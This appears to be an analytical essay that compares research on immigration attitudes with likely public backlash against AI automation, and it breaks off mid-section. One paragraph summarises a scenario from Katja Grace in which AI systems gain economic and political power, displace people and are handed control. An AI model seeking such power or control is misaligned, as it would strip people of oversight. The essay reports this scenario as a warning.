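# Will Public Backlash Against AI Automation Follow the Pattern of Immigration Attitudes?

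## What research on immigration attitudes found

Backlash against AI automation is public opposition to using AI for work that people now do. It becomes political when people ask governments to slow, limit, tax or ban the technology, or to block the data centres that run it. In a survey conducted on 24–28 September, 64% of American adults said AI is moving too fast (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). That figure doesn't show who will press for limits, or why. Workers whose jobs are most at risk may lead, as may people in safe jobs who dislike what they believe AI is doing to their country.

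Since the 1990s, political scientists and economists have studied whether the people who face job competition from immigrants are the most opposed to immigration. *Public Attitudes Toward Immigration* (Hainmueller and Hopkins, 2014) reviewed about 100 studies from more than two dozen countries and found little evidence that people judge immigration by its effect on their own finances. AI can also bring new competition for jobs. If opinion on AI works the same way, expert estimates of which occupations AI could take over will be a poor guide to who wants AI restricted.

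### Whose harm, and what kind of harm

Research on immigration attitudes classifies objections by whether the perceived harm is to the individual or to society, and by whether it is economic or cultural, which gives four kinds of objection. A personal concern, also called a pocketbook concern or self-interest, is a worry about one's own job, wages or bills. A sociotropic concern is a worry about effects on the country or society as a whole. Economic harm affects jobs, income and taxes, and a perceived danger to such material interests is called a realistic threat. Cultural harm affects identity, language, values and way of life, and a perceived danger to these is called a symbolic threat.

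| | Economic | Cultural |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A builder expects immigrant builders to pull down his own pay. | A commuter feels uneasy at hearing a foreign language on her own station platform. |
| Sociotropic | A nurse with a secure job thinks that immigrants without work will cost the country more than they contribute. | A retired teacher fears that the national language and customs are fading. |

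Researchers who write about self-interest nearly always mean economic concerns, such as a builder's worry that immigrants will compete for his work. The literature has no settled way to classify the reaction of a commuter who encounters immigrants on her train, although there is evidence that such reactions occur. In a field experiment that Hainmueller and Hopkins describe, Enos (2014) placed Spanish speakers on randomly chosen train platforms around Boston for two weeks. Riders of those trains then expressed less support for immigration than riders of matched trains.

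Writers often confuse the two distinctions. Alesina and Tabellini (2022), in *The Political Effects of Immigration*, refer to "cultural (or, socio-tropic)" factors, as if every worry about the nation were a worry about its culture. But the nurse in the grid has a worry that is both sociotropic and economic. Hainmueller and Hopkins also blur the line, by defining symbolic threats broadly enough to include threats to the national economy. This confusion affects how one reads the evidence, because a study that finds no role for personal concern rules out the builder as the typical opponent but does not show whether the nurse or the teacher is more typical.

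### The labour market competition hypothesis

Economists took up the builder's case partly because it has a precise theory behind it. Suppose an economy has low-skilled and high-skilled workers, and an immigrant can replace any native with the same level of skill. When low-skilled immigrants arrive, employers have more low-skilled workers to choose from, so low-skilled wages fall or some low-skilled natives lose their jobs. High-skilled workers become relatively scarce, so their wages rise. If natives foresee this and care about their own pay, low-skilled natives should oppose the immigrants and high-skilled natives should favour them. If the immigrants are engineers, the prediction reverses, and native engineers should object while native builders should be pleased.

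Economists call this the factor proportions model. It implies that people will oppose whatever competes with their own skills for work, which is known as the labour market competition hypothesis. The hypothesis is easy to test because its prediction reverses for high-skilled immigrants, whom high-skilled workers should oppose most. Few rival theories predict, for example, that engineers will be the people most opposed to admitting foreign engineers.

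Early evidence seemed to support the labour market competition model. Scheve and Slaughter (2001), in *Labor Market Competition And Individual Preferences Over Immigration Policy*, used the 1992, 1994 and 1996 waves of the American National Election Study and measured skill by years of education and by wages. They found that less-skilled workers were significantly more likely to want immigration limited. Mayda (2006) used international surveys from 1995 to 1997 and found that skilled people were more favourable to immigration than unskilled people. The gap was widest in countries where natives were highly skilled compared with the immigrants, which is where skilled natives should gain most under the model. Mayda concluded that fears about the labour market "play a key and robust role" in forming preferences.

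The hypothesis fit the data imperfectly from the start. Scheve and Slaughter found no evidence that the link between skill and opinion was stronger in communities with many immigrants. This does not rule the hypothesis out, because workers can move and so spread a local wage effect across the country.

A deeper problem was that interviewers for the American study asked whether the number of immigrants should go up or down without specifying what kind of immigrants. Reading the answers as support for the hypothesis requires assuming that respondents were picturing low-skilled immigrants and that education is a good proxy for skill. But educated people also differ from others in many other ways, including their attitudes to foreigners and to cultural diversity.

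The economics was also less settled than the simple model suggests. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Margalit (2015), in *Do concerns about labor market competition shape attitudes toward immigration?*, point out that the prediction of falling wages depends on a closed economy. In a small economy open to trade, an inflow of low-skilled labour can change what the country produces and imports without changing wages. Investors may also respond to a larger workforce by adding capital, which softens any fall in pay. Empirical estimates range from substantial losses for native workers to small long-run gains, and Alesina and Tabellini judge that most studies find zero or positive effects on natives. The hypothesis about opinion could still be right, since people may fear a loss that never comes, but its defenders have to explain why workers would hold that fear so firmly.

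### Four tests

Hainmueller and Hiscox (2007) distinguished between kinds of immigrant, which earlier work had not done. According to Hainmueller and Hopkins, the 2007 paper used 2003 European Social Survey data from 22 countries and found that more-skilled natives were more supportive of every type of immigration, whatever the immigrants' skills. The pattern also held among people who were neither working nor looking for work. Such people have no wage for an immigrant to undercut, so competition cannot explain the link between education and opinion in that group.

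Hainmueller and Hiscox (2010) followed their correlational study from three years earlier with an experiment. In a nationwide American survey, they randomly varied whether the question was about highly skilled or low-skilled immigrants. Natives with more education were again more supportive of both. They also tested another form of self-interest, the fear of higher taxes to pay for poor immigrants. If this fear shaped attitudes, richer natives should object most to low-skilled immigrants, because they pay more of those taxes. Rich and poor natives were equally opposed to low-skilled immigrants.

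Hainmueller and colleagues designed a survey to address the objection that national samples contain too few workers from any one industry to reveal competition where it is strongest. Between September 2010 and February 2011, they questioned employees in 12 American industries, chosen to differ widely in their reliance on immigrants and in the skills they demand. About 7% of workers in educational services were foreign-born, compared with about 27% in food manufacturing. The main analysis covers 4,071 native workers. Each judged four groups of immigrants, defined by whether they were highly skilled or low-skilled and whether they were familiar or unfamiliar with American values and traditions.

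The test comes down to the sign of one number. In simplified form, the statistical model is:

support = α + δ × education + θ × high-skilled + γ × (education × high-skilled) + controls

The variable "high-skilled" equals 1 when the question is about highly skilled immigrants and 0 when it is about low-skilled ones. So δ measures how support for low-skilled immigration changes with the respondent's own education, and δ + γ measures the same for high-skilled immigration. If workers fear competition, δ should be positive, and γ should be negative enough to make δ + γ negative. The estimate for δ was 0.283. The estimate for γ was 0.078 with a standard error of 0.025, so it was more than three standard errors above zero, whereas the hypothesis predicted a negative value.

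Among workers with no more than a high school education, 9% wanted more low-skilled immigrants and 16% wanted more highly skilled ones. Among workers with graduate degrees, the figures were 32% and 53%. The most educated workers were the most likely to want more highly skilled immigrants, even though in theory they had the most to fear from them.

The effect of education on support for immigration differed little between industries. In some economic models, skills are tied to particular industries, so the effect should depend on how skill-intensive the industry is. But moving from some college to a graduate degree raised support for highly skilled immigration by 29 percentage points in industries with low skill intensity and by 27 points in those with high skill intensity. Hainmueller and colleagues got the same main results when they used a measure closer to action, whether respondents would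 have an email with their views sent to their member of Congress. They caution that although their survey could show that competition explains little, they had not designed it to test what explains the rest.

*Economic and Cultural Drivers of Immigrant Support Worldwide*, by Valentino, Soroka and colleagues, is the widest test. It drew on more than 18,000 interviews in 11 countries, including the United States, Denmark, Japan and South Korea. Most of the interviews took place in 2010 and the rest between 2011 and 2013. Each respondent read short biographies of two young men who hoped to immigrate. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to read about either a computer programmer and an engineer, or workers in construction and landscaping. They also altered the men's photographs to vary their skin tone, and varied whether the biographies mentioned a wife and children. One man in each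 pair came from Kuwait (Morocco in the Spanish survey) and the other from a different source country, such as Mexico or Sri Lanka. Respondents then said whether each man should receive a work permit, how long he should stay, and whether he should eventually become a citizen.

People in every country preferred skilled immigrants. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, having a high-status job raised support for an immigrant by 0.12 on average, from about 0.06 in France to 0.22 in Denmark. High-status natives did not react against high-status immigrants in any of the countries in the way that the labour market competition hypothesis predicts.

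Before the 11-country analysis was complete, Hainmueller and Hopkins had already called the hypothesis "something of a zombie theory" because it persisted despite repeatedly failing tests. They acknowledge that studies of narrow, heavily exposed groups have found some role for self-interest. They also think it is too early to dismiss fear of higher taxes as an explanation, since researchers have tested it much less. But among the general public, the evidence against the labour-market version of the hypothesis is unusually consistent for survey research.

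### Mainly culture, and to a lesser extent the economy

Hainmueller and Hopkins conclude that attitudes toward immigration follow "sociotropic" concerns, which are concerns about its effects on the nation as a whole, mainly cultural and "to a lesser extent" economic. The strong finding is that people think about the nation more than about themselves. The common summary, "culture beats economics", omits this and understates the economic concerns, which still count.

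Using American surveys from 1992 and 1994, Citrin and colleagues (1997) found that respondents' own economic circumstances did little to predict whether they wanted immigration restricted, while pessimism about the national economy was a much better predictor. Similarly, older research on elections found that voters' views of the national economy predict their choices better than their own finances do.

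The clearest early evidence that cultural concerns matter more than economic ones comes from a Dutch survey conducted in 1997 and 1998. Sniderman and colleagues (2004) described immigrants who would fit in poorly with either the culture or the economy, and respondents were significantly more opposed to those who would fit in poorly with the culture. Using European data from 2002, Card and colleagues (2012) estimated that concerns about a country's culture and social life were two to five times as important as concerns about wages and taxes. According to Alesina and Tabellini, cultural and social concerns also accounted for about 70% of the gap in attitudes between high-skilled and low-skilled natives, while economic concerns accounted for about 15%. Scheve and Slaughter had inferred a fear of competition from that same gap.

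Valentino and colleagues, by contrast, interpret their 11-country experiment as evidence of sociotropic economic threat. In their view, people at every social level prefer skilled immigrants because they expect them to be better for the national economy. Having a wife and children reduced support for a low-skilled applicant but not for a high-skilled one, as one would expect if respondents were considering the cost to the country. This difference was statistically significant in 6 of the 11 countries. Skin tone had almost no effect. Middle Eastern origin lowered support by only 0.02 on average, although the reduction reached 0.08 in France and 0.06 in the United States.

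In the same data, resentment of minorities was associated with a much larger difference in support. In the five countries where the researchers measured resentment of Black people or of minorities in general, support was between 0.3 and nearly 0.6 lower at the highest level of resentment than at the lowest. This is a correlation that compares people at opposite ends of a scale, so it is not directly comparable with the effect of a randomised change of job, but it is still hard to reconcile with a mainly economic explanation. The economic explanation also relies partly on ruling out alternatives, because a preference shared by all social classes excludes several forms of self-interest but doesn't show why respondents held it.

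Part of the disagreement comes from what respondents were judging. Hainmueller and Hopkins note that national economic considerations matter more when people assess individual immigrants, such as a young engineer who supports his ailing father, and that feelings of threat matter more when they assess immigration policy, such as how many foreigners to let in. They also acknowledge that few studies had measured economic and cultural worries about the nation side by side. The evidence that cultural concerns outweigh economic ones is therefore weaker than the evidence that concerns about the nation outweigh personal ones.

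### Conjoint experiments and the preferred immigrant

Simple experiments have trouble separating the effects of different traits. If Americans react differently to a Mexican and a German applicant, the cause might be language, expected education, religion or race, because the country of origin brings all of these to mind. Conjoint experiments, a method borrowed from marketing research, address this by showing respondents profiles of invented people, with many traits varied independently and at random, and asking whom they would admit. Researchers then compare the admission rates for profiles with different versions of a trait. Because the other traits balance out on average, the difference between the rates estimates the effect of that trait alone.

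*The Hidden American Immigration Consensus* (Hainmueller and Hopkins, circulated in 2012 and published in 2015) used the method to study which immigrants Americans would admit. The invented applicants differed in nine traits, including education, occupation, work experience, plans for work, command of English and country of origin. Applicants with no plans to work were 33 percentage points less likely to win support than those with a job contract. Respondents favoured educated people in high-status occupations who spoke good English and had never entered the country without authorisation.

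The consensus in the title is the similarity of these preferences across respondents. Old and young, rich and poor, Democrats and Republicans, and people in quite different positions in the labour market preferred much the same kinds of immigrants. Theories of self-interest predict that preferences will vary with what people stand to lose, but here they barely varied.

The experiment is less informative about whether economic or cultural concerns drive attitudes to immigration. An applicant without plans to work may look like a burden on public funds, but he may also offend a belief that work is part of being American. Good English suggests both a more productive worker and an easier cultural fit. Hainmueller and Hopkins raise these ambiguities, which randomisation cannot remove because each trait has both an economic and a cultural meaning.

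Answers to hypothetical questions can also understate prejudice. Until 2003, many Swiss municipalities let residents vote on individual applications for citizenship. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013) collected more than 2,400 of these votes, held in 44 municipalities from 1973 onwards. Country of origin was the best single predictor of rejection. Applicants from Yugoslavia and Turkey were about 15 and 13 percentage points less likely to succeed than applicants from northern and western Europe. In comparable opinion surveys, differences by origin were much smaller or even reversed.

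### Doubts about the sociotropic account

Hainmueller and Hopkins's most serious doubt about their own conclusion concers cause and effect. Many studies explain one attitude by another. When a respondent says that immigration damages the national culture and also that it should fall, the researcher treats the first answer as the reason for the second. The order could be the reverse, because someone who already dislikes immigrants will readily agree that they harm the culture, the economy and anything else the survey mentions. Statisticians call this problem endogeneity. It makes sociotropic explanations in particular look stronger than they are, because hostility to immigrants can change a respondent's view of the nation's prospects but not their occupation.

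Later experiments found that correcting people's beliefs about immigration changed their attitudes in some cases but not in others. In seven survey experiments over more than ten years, Hopkins and colleagues (2019) told Americans the true size of the immigrant population, which most people overestimate. Respondents accepted the correction but opposed immigration as much as before, so their overestimates probably hadn't caused their opposition. Haaland and Roth (2020) instead corrected beliefs about immigration's effect on the labour market, and support for immigration rose. Some economic beliefs therefore do affect opinion, though a belief about the labour market can concern one's own job as well as everyone's.

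The concepts are also loosely defined. Researchers often use "culture" to label whatever economics doesn't explain, and Hainmueller and Hopkins admit that the claim that culture matters "has less content than meets the eye". Language and skin tone would both count as cultural, but language affects how natives see an immigrant and skin tone mostly does not. Hainmueller and Hopkins consider whether this may be because natives reward or punish what they think an immigrant can control. A theory that specified which cultural traits provoke opposition, and under what conditions, would be more useful for predicting reactions to something new.

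Hainmueller and Hopkins found research on immigration attitudes "surprisingly divorced" from research on parties and ideology. Few studies had examined how far people follow party cues, the signals parties and their leaders give about where they stand on an issue. This omission could matter a great deal, since Hopkins (2010) found that Americans in places with growing immigrant populations held more restrictive views only when immigration was prominent in national politics. Hainmueller and Hopkins add that self-interest may affect what people do more than what they tell interviewers, and that organised groups can have a large stake in immigration even when the public has little.

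Later research partly avoids the endogeneity problem by starting from the arrival of immigrants instead of from opinions about them. Alesina and Tabellini (2024) reviewed this work in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, and in the 2022 working paper they conclude that it points to non-economic forces being more important. Their best example is Tabellini (2020), which found that immigration to American cities in the early twentieth century raised employment among natives, whichever countries the immigrants came from. But support for the 1920s laws that closed the border to most Europeans increased only in response to immigrants whose languages were far from English or who came from countries without a Protestant majority.

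Alesina and Tabellini nonetheless warn against dismissing economic explanations. Halla and colleagues (2017) found that inflows of unskilled immigrants in Austria raised the vote for the far-right Freedom Party, while inflows of skilled immigrants did not. The effects were larger where more natives were unemployed. Voters may have been reacting to competition for jobs, or they may have associated unskilled immigrants with crime and crowded public services. Immigration can impose short-run losses on particular groups even when the country gains, and people can believe in losses that have not occurred.

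Politicians and the media can also give an economic grievance a cultural target. A worker whose wages have stagnated may hear for years that foreigners are destroying the national way of life, and come to describe his discontent in those terms. A survey would then record a cultural concern, and researchers could not tell from his answer that it began with his wages.

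## The case that AI opposition will follow the immigration pattern

If opinion on AI follows the immigration pattern, demand for limits will come mainly from people who think AI is bad for their country, whether or not it threatens their own jobs. A retired teacher who dislikes what AI is doing to schools and friendships may want restrictions more than a bookkeeper whose job is at risk does. Few writers defend this position as a whole. The case for it draws partly on a long line of research finding that self-interest explains little of people's political opinions, and partly on a comparison between AI and immigrants. Several public figures have made that comparison, but without asking who will oppose AI or why.

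### Self-interest is a weak guide to most opinions

Governing parties tend to lose votes when the economy does badly. Before surveys were widely available, most observers thought this happened because voters were reacting to their own finances (Lockerbie 2006, *Economics and Politics*). Kinder and Kiewiet (1979), in *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior*, checked this against data on individual voters in American congressional elections from 1956 to 1976. People who were unhappy with their finances or had recently been unemployed showed little inclination to punish the governing party's candidates. Votes depended more on people's views of general business conditions, and most of all on which party they trusted to manage the national economy. Those views had little to do with their own economic troubles.

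Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, similarly found that measures of self-interest had very little effect on opinions about unemployment, national health insurance, law and order, and busing, the practice of sending children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to end racial segregation. Self-interest here means a personal stake in a policy, such as the unemployed have in unemployment policy and parents have in busing. Long-standing attitudes such as party loyalty and ideology had major effects.

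David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed the research in the early 1990s and reached the same general conclusion. Hainmueller and Hopkins present their findings on immigration as another case of this wider pattern. In *Open versus Closed*, Johnston, Lavine and Federico (2017) extend the pattern to economic policy, where self-interest ought to be strongest. They find that politically active citizens use their economic opinions to express their personality and cultural commitments.

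One explanation is that people often can't tell how a policy will affect them. To judge a national health insurance scheme by its effect on her own budget, a voter would have to predict her illnesses, her taxes and what her employer would do with the money it saved on premiums. But she can read in the news every month how the country is doing. People also tend to blame their own misfortunes on private causes, such as a bad manager, which may be why the unemployed voters in Kinder and Kiewiet's data did not blame the government.

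This account doesn't require voters to be altruists. Lockerbie discusses the political scientist Robert Lane's suggestion that people who cannot see how a policy will affect them may use national conditions as a guide. A voter who reasons this way would look sociotropic in a survey even if she cared only about herself.

Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban, who wrote *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind*, acknowledge in an article for ProSocial World that most scholars consider self-interest "not a major determinant of issue attitudes or voting choices", but they disagree sharply. Sears and colleagues measured short-term self-interest, and they would have found more of it under a broader definition that included the lasting interests of a person's class, race or religious group. Lockerbie found that both personal and national concerns matter when the survey questions are well worded.

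Research on voting also has a statistical weakness. Suppose the change in a household's income is *g* + *e*, where *g* is the part the government caused and *e* is the part due to private events such as a promotion or a divorce. If *g* is about the same for everyone in a given year, nearly all the differences between households in a single survey come from *e*. Voters who care only about their own money, but sensibly hold the government responsible only for *g*, will then seem not to care about their finances at all. Research on AI can reduce this problem by asking people how they expect AI in particular to affect their jobs.

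### AI's personal effects are even harder to foresee

A builder can at least see who else is looking for work on his site, while a bookkeeper has to guess whether AI will soon be able to handle her firm's accounts and whether her employer will buy it. If he does, she may lose her job or keep it to check the software's work. Cheaper bookkeeping might bring in more clients, but she might also have to compete with bookkeepers whom other firms have laid off.

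People in apparently safe jobs face similar uncertainty. AI can't yet replace plumbers, but office workers who lose their jobs may retrain as plumbers, and plumbers' customers may have less to spend. Estimates of how exposed occupations are to AI don't resolve this uncertainty, because they count both work that AI could help with and work it could take over.

People who can't tell how AI affects them personally are likely to judge it by what they think it is doing to society. There is some evidence for this from other issues. According to Wikisum's summary, *When Self-Interest Matters* (Chong, Citrin and Conley, 2001) argues that people with a clear stake in an issue take positions that match it, while people without one are more easily swayed by arguments about the effects on society as a whole.

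The same finding limits the argument. A translator who has lost half her clients to AI has a clear stake, and her opinion of AI should reflect it. The more people have such a stake, the less reason there is to expect attitudes toward AI to resemble attitudes toward immigration. The argument is therefore strongest while most people are still unsure how AI will affect them.

### AI as an immigrant

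Immigration provokes worries about identity as well as income, and supporters of this view argue that AI does too. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made this argument most fully at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in dig.watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari told leaders that every country would soon face "a severe identity crisis and also an immigration crisis". He said the immigrants would be millions of AIs, which travel at the speed of light and need no visas.

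Harari said people commonly complain that human immigrants take jobs, change the culture and are politically disloyal. He doubted that these complaints were true of all human immigrants but said they would "definitely be true of the AI immigrants". He said AI would take many jobs and change religion and romance. Parents who dislike a son's or daughter's immigrant boyfriend would have to get used to an AI boyfriend. AI would probably be loyal to a company or government in the United States or China. He also expected benefits, including AI doctors and teachers.

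In his talk, Harari described an identity crisis over thinking. He said people have always known that cheetahs run faster than they do, but have defined themselves by their ability to think. If thinking means putting words in order, he said, AI is becoming better at it than they are. Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the session, was less sure that this would matter. She said people still enjoy the Olympics although machines are faster than athletes, and that she would value a book by Harari more than one by an AI. If most people feel as she does, AI could outperform them at many things without seeming to threaten who they are.

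Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers, makes a similar comparison in *AI: Artificial Immigrants* (2026), describing advanced AI as immigration "as envisioned in the conservative nightmare". In this scenario, a society admits large numbers of newcomers for their cheap labour, although they may not share its values. The newcomers undercut wages, gain economic, political and cultural power, and eventually push aside the original population, including those who first profited from them. Meanwhile, half the locals befriend them and try to hand over control. Grace takes no position on whether this picture is fair to human immigrants, but she thinks it fits AI better because AI's values could be far more alien and its numbers far larger.

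Harari and Grace used the comparison to warn about AI, whereas Joe Allen, an ally of Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, has used it to campaign against it. Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating 'Algorithmic Immigrants'* describes a debate in Dallas in September 2026 between Allen and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Allen called AI "the greater replacement", an allusion to the conspiracy theory that elites are replacing white populations with immigrants. Asked what he had against data centres, he compared them to mosques, whose worshippers, he said, "don't want the same future I do". Although Allen mentioned jobs, he was appealing to people who fear for their way of life.

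The language of replacement has appeal on the left too. That month, the historian of racism Ibram X. Kendi attacked the same conspiracy theory in the article *Black and Brown People Are Not Coming to Replace You. Unregulated AI Is* (2026). Kendi wants people to fear being replaced by AI instead of by immigrants, whereas Allen wants hostility to immigrants to extend to AI as well.

These comparisons show which arguments the public is hearing, but they are poor evidence of what the public thinks. They also overlook that opponents of immigration usually want to protect a national identity, while the identity in Harari's talk is one that all humans share, including immigrants. AI may look foreign in countries that import it from America or China, but less so in America itself.

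Other public figures have presented AI as an alternative to immigrants. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI would displace so many jobs that it was hard to see why countries should have large-scale immigration (Slashdot, *Palantir CEO Says AI To Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete*). *Here's How AI Could Help End Mass Migration* (Bolt, 2026) reports a similar argument by the conservative activist Christopher Rufo. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024) note in *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* that the Parti Québécois, a nationalist party in Quebec, had proposed using automation in place of immigrant labour, and they warn that such a platform could appeal to voters who worry about cultural change.

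A voter who accepted that platform would oppose immigration and welcome AI for the same cultural reasons. The position allows for this because it claims that opinions on the two issues have the same kinds of causes, and a person may still see a threat in one but not the other. But if many voters came to see machines as a way to keep their country as it is, they would be unlikely to see AI as much of a symbolic threat.

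### Five predictions

The position is useful only if evidence could show it to be wrong. It implies five predictions, each of which could be tested and proved false.

| | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sociotropic worry about AI predicts support for AI restrictions better than perceived job risk does. | Perceived job risk predicts support equally well or better. |
| 2 | Symbolic threat does more than realistic threat to raise support for restrictions. | Worry about jobs, income, resources or safety does as much or more. |
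| 3 | Less educated people want more restriction, whatever their own occupational exposure. | Among people with equal exposure, education makes no difference, or the more educated want more restriction. |
| 4 | People in different occupations agree on which uses of AI are acceptable. | People accept AI in other occupations but reject it in their own. |
| 5 | Restrictions win politically only when AI is salient and its opponents care more about the issue than its supporters do. | Restrictions win where few voters care about AI, or where its supporters care as much as its opponents. |

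In simplified form, a test of the first prediction would estimate this model from a survey:

support for restrictions = α + β × perceived job risk + γ × sociotropic worry + controls

If the survey measures both worries on the same scale, γ should be larger than β. But the comparison can understate the role of self-interest. Suppose a bookkeeper fears for her job and therefore concludes that AI is bad for the country. The model will attribute much of her opposition to sociotropic worry, although it began with her job. As with immigration, people who already dislike AI may also report worries about the country to justify their dislike.

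The order of the questions can bias the result in the other direction. Sears and Lau (1983), in *Inducing Apparently Self-Interested Political Preferences*, found effects of self-interest mainly in surveys that had prompted respondents to think about their own circumstances or about politics. They suspected that respondents were briefly trying to look consistent. A survey with questions about a person's job just before questions about banning AI may therefore exaggerate the link. An experiment is a fairer test. Researchers could, for example, tell a randomly chosen group of respondents about the risk to their own occupation and tell the others about the effects on the country.

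The prediction about symbolic threat could fail even if sociotropic worry proves the stronger influence, because a fear of mass unemployment is both sociotropic and realistic. AI also raises fears about physical safety, including human extinction, which count as realistic threats and have no close equivalent in immigration. The prediction is therefore riskier for AI than for immigration. Threats to work are also hard to classify as realistic or symbolic, because a job provides both an income and a sense of identity.

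The labour market competition hypothesis implies that educated people will want more restriction of AI than less educated people, because AI can do much of the work of lawyers, programmers and other educated office workers. The immigration pattern implies that they will want less, but this depends on why educated people are more favourable to immigration. Hainmueller and Hopkins point to their attitudes to foreigners and cultural diversity, and to their greater optimism about immigration's economic effects. Only the optimism has an obvious counterpart in opinion on AI.

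Americans in very different jobs prefer much the same immigrants. If attitudes toward AI follow this pattern, people in different occupations should also object to much the same uses of AI. Researchers could test this prediction with a conjoint experiment that varies what an AI system does, whom it replaces and who checks its work. If nurses and lawyers both accepted AI for scheduling and both rejected it for sentencing criminals, that would fit the prediction. If lawyers objected to AI mainly in law and nurses mainly in nursing, self-interest would be the better explanation. Agreement across occupations wouldn't by itself show that culture was the reason, since people in every occupation might share the same fear of dangerous mistakes.

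The last prediction is that restrictions on AI will win only if the issue is salient and opponents of AI feel more strongly about it than supporters do. Politicians can ignore a majority that favours restrictions if few of its members would change their vote over the issue. *Artificial Debates*, an essay on the politics of AI, argues that some political force will notice the unused anger and build a movement around banning AI. Its reasoning is that a promise to stop AI taking jobs will beat a thoughtful retraining programme, just as "build a wall" beat managed immigration as a slogan. Such a movement could still fail under the prediction, which treats salience and stronger feeling among opponents as necessary but not sufficient. The prediction would be wrong if a well-organised profession quietly persuaded legislators to keep AI out of its work while most voters were paying attention to something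 else.

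## The case that self-interest will count for more with AI

One can accept nearly all the evidence on immigration and still expect opinion on AI to differ. On this view, job competition explains little of the opposition to immigration because few workers compete with immigrants for jobs. If AI threatens many more jobs, and more visibly, the workers with the most to lose should lead the demand for limits on AI.

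### Where self-interest appears in research on immigration

*Economic Explanations for Opposition to Immigration* (Malhotra, Margalit and Mo, 2013) distinguishes between the prevalence of a threat (how many people face it) and its conditional impact (how strongly it affects those people). Cultural threat is high on both, since a builder and an engineer can both feel that the same immigrants are changing their country. A threat to jobs may affect a few people strongly and still not show up in a national average. *Are American Workers Economically Threatened by Immigrants?* (2014), a summary of the study, gives the example of American nurses, who might not mind visas for computer scientists but could well object to bringing in nurses from the Philippines.

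To measure conditional impact, the researchers needed workers who clearly competed with one kind of immigrant, so they chose technology workers and holders of the H-1B, an American visa for skilled foreign workers. About half of recent H-1B holders worked in computing, and 52% were born in India. The choice also helped separate economic threat from cultural threat, because low-skilled Americans often feel both, whereas technology workers are highly educated and tend to be less hostile to foreigners. The team surveyed 1,134 people online over three weeks in 2009, in 75 counties with many technology workers, according to Zacharia (2013), in *Neil Malhotra*, an article from Stanford's business school.

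Hainmueller and Hopkins report that technology workers were 7 to 10 percentage points more opposed to these visas than workers in other sectors. The original study's summary gives a gap of 11 points, and 10 points for technology workers who expressed no sense of cultural threat. The gap was wider for technology workers who felt insecure in their jobs. Yet technology workers were no more likely than others to oppose Indian immigration in general. They seem to have objected to competitors for their jobs, regardless of nationality.

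Hainmueller and Hopkins treat this as a limited exception. Less than 5% of the American labour force worked in high technology, and they note that Malhotra and colleagues regarded the result as an upper bound, having chosen a case where competition was especially likely to matter. Yotam Margalit, one of Malhotra's co-authors, also co-wrote the survey of 12 industries that found little sign that job competition shaped attitudes. But that survey asked about highly skilled and low-skilled immigrants in general, and a nurse might not think of "highly skilled immigrants" as rivals for nursing jobs. The two results are compatible if people react mainly to competitors they can recognise.

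An upper bound on how strongly a threat affects people says nothing about how many people will face it. As a rough calculation:

effect on average opinion = share of workers under threat × extra opposition among them

If 5% of workers are under threat and this raises their opposition by 10 points, average opposition among all workers rises by half a point. If AI threatened 40% of workers and had the same effect on them, the average would rise by 4 points.

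Self-interest would also be easier to detect. A survey of 1,000 workers would include about 50 from a group that makes up 5% of the workforce. The standard error of the gap between them and everyone else would be about 7 points, so a true gap of 10 points could easily be mistaken for chance. If 400 of the 1,000 were under threat, the standard error would fall to about 3 points, and the same gap would stand out. Still, a 4-point shift in national opinion is modest. For self-interest to dominate, AI would have to provoke stronger reactions than foreign programmers did, or the workers it threatens would need more political influence than their numbers suggest.

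### Costs other than lost work

Immigration can also affect a household's taxes, public services and shopping bills. In *Self-interest, beliefs, and policy opinions*, Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2017) argue that earlier researchers underestimated self-interest because they focused on jobs and inferred people's interests from facts such as their education. Gerber and colleagues instead asked people directly what they expected to happen to their own households.

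YouGov surveyed 2,000 Americans for the researchers on 7–16 September 2013. Respondents rated their own skills and said whether they wanted more immigrants with high skills and more with low skills. The researchers then randomly assigned most respondents to questions about one of these two groups, including whether more such immigrants would cause someone in the household to lose a job or wages, raise the household's taxes, reduce its access to government services, or raise the prices it paid. Further questions covered the national economy and American culture.

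Respondents saw slightly more threat to their household's jobs and pay from immigrants at their own skill level, as economic theory predicts. On a scale from 0 to 1, highly skilled respondents rated the threat at 0.56 from highly skilled immigrants and 0.52 from low-skilled ones. Low-skilled respondents rated it at 0.62 from highly skilled immigrants and 0.64 from low-skilled ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

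Taxes mattered more. Both groups of respondents thought low-skilled immigrants were more likely than high-skilled ones to raise their taxes, and this worry was the best predictor of whether they expected low-skilled immigration to hurt their household overall. This suggests that self-interest may explain a result that had counted heavily against the labour market competition hypothesis. An engineer may prefer foreign engineers to foreign labourers because she fears a higher tax bill more than competition for her job.

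To compare household worries with national ones, Gerber and colleagues estimated a model of this form:

opposition = α + β × household harm + γ × harm to the national economy + δ × cultural threat + controls

The strictest version also controlled for opposition to the other type of immigrant, which helps to remove the effect of a general dislike of immigration. In that version, people with the gloomiest view of their household's prospects scored 0.24 higher on opposition to low-skilled immigrants than people with the brightest view, other things being equal (β = 0.24). For highly skilled immigrants, the difference was only 0.09 and not statistically significant.

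These are correlations, and they have the same weakness as the evidence for sociotropic concern. Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have predicted harm to their own finances to justify a dislike of immigrants. They also found that expectations about the household's taxes and about taxes in the country as a whole were strongly correlated (0.7 to 0.8), so people who say they worry about their own taxes may partly be worried about the nation's.

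The survey shows how much a narrow definition of self-interest can miss. A retired couple have no jobs to lose to AI, but they may oppose a nearby data centre because they expect it to raise their electricity bill. A researcher who asked only about work would not record that concern.

### How AI differs from immigration

The immigrants who dominate public debate in many countries compete mainly for low-skilled work, whereas AI also threatens the jobs of educated office workers. These workers tend to have experience dealing with institutions, and many belong to organisations that already negotiate their pay or decide who may practise their profession.

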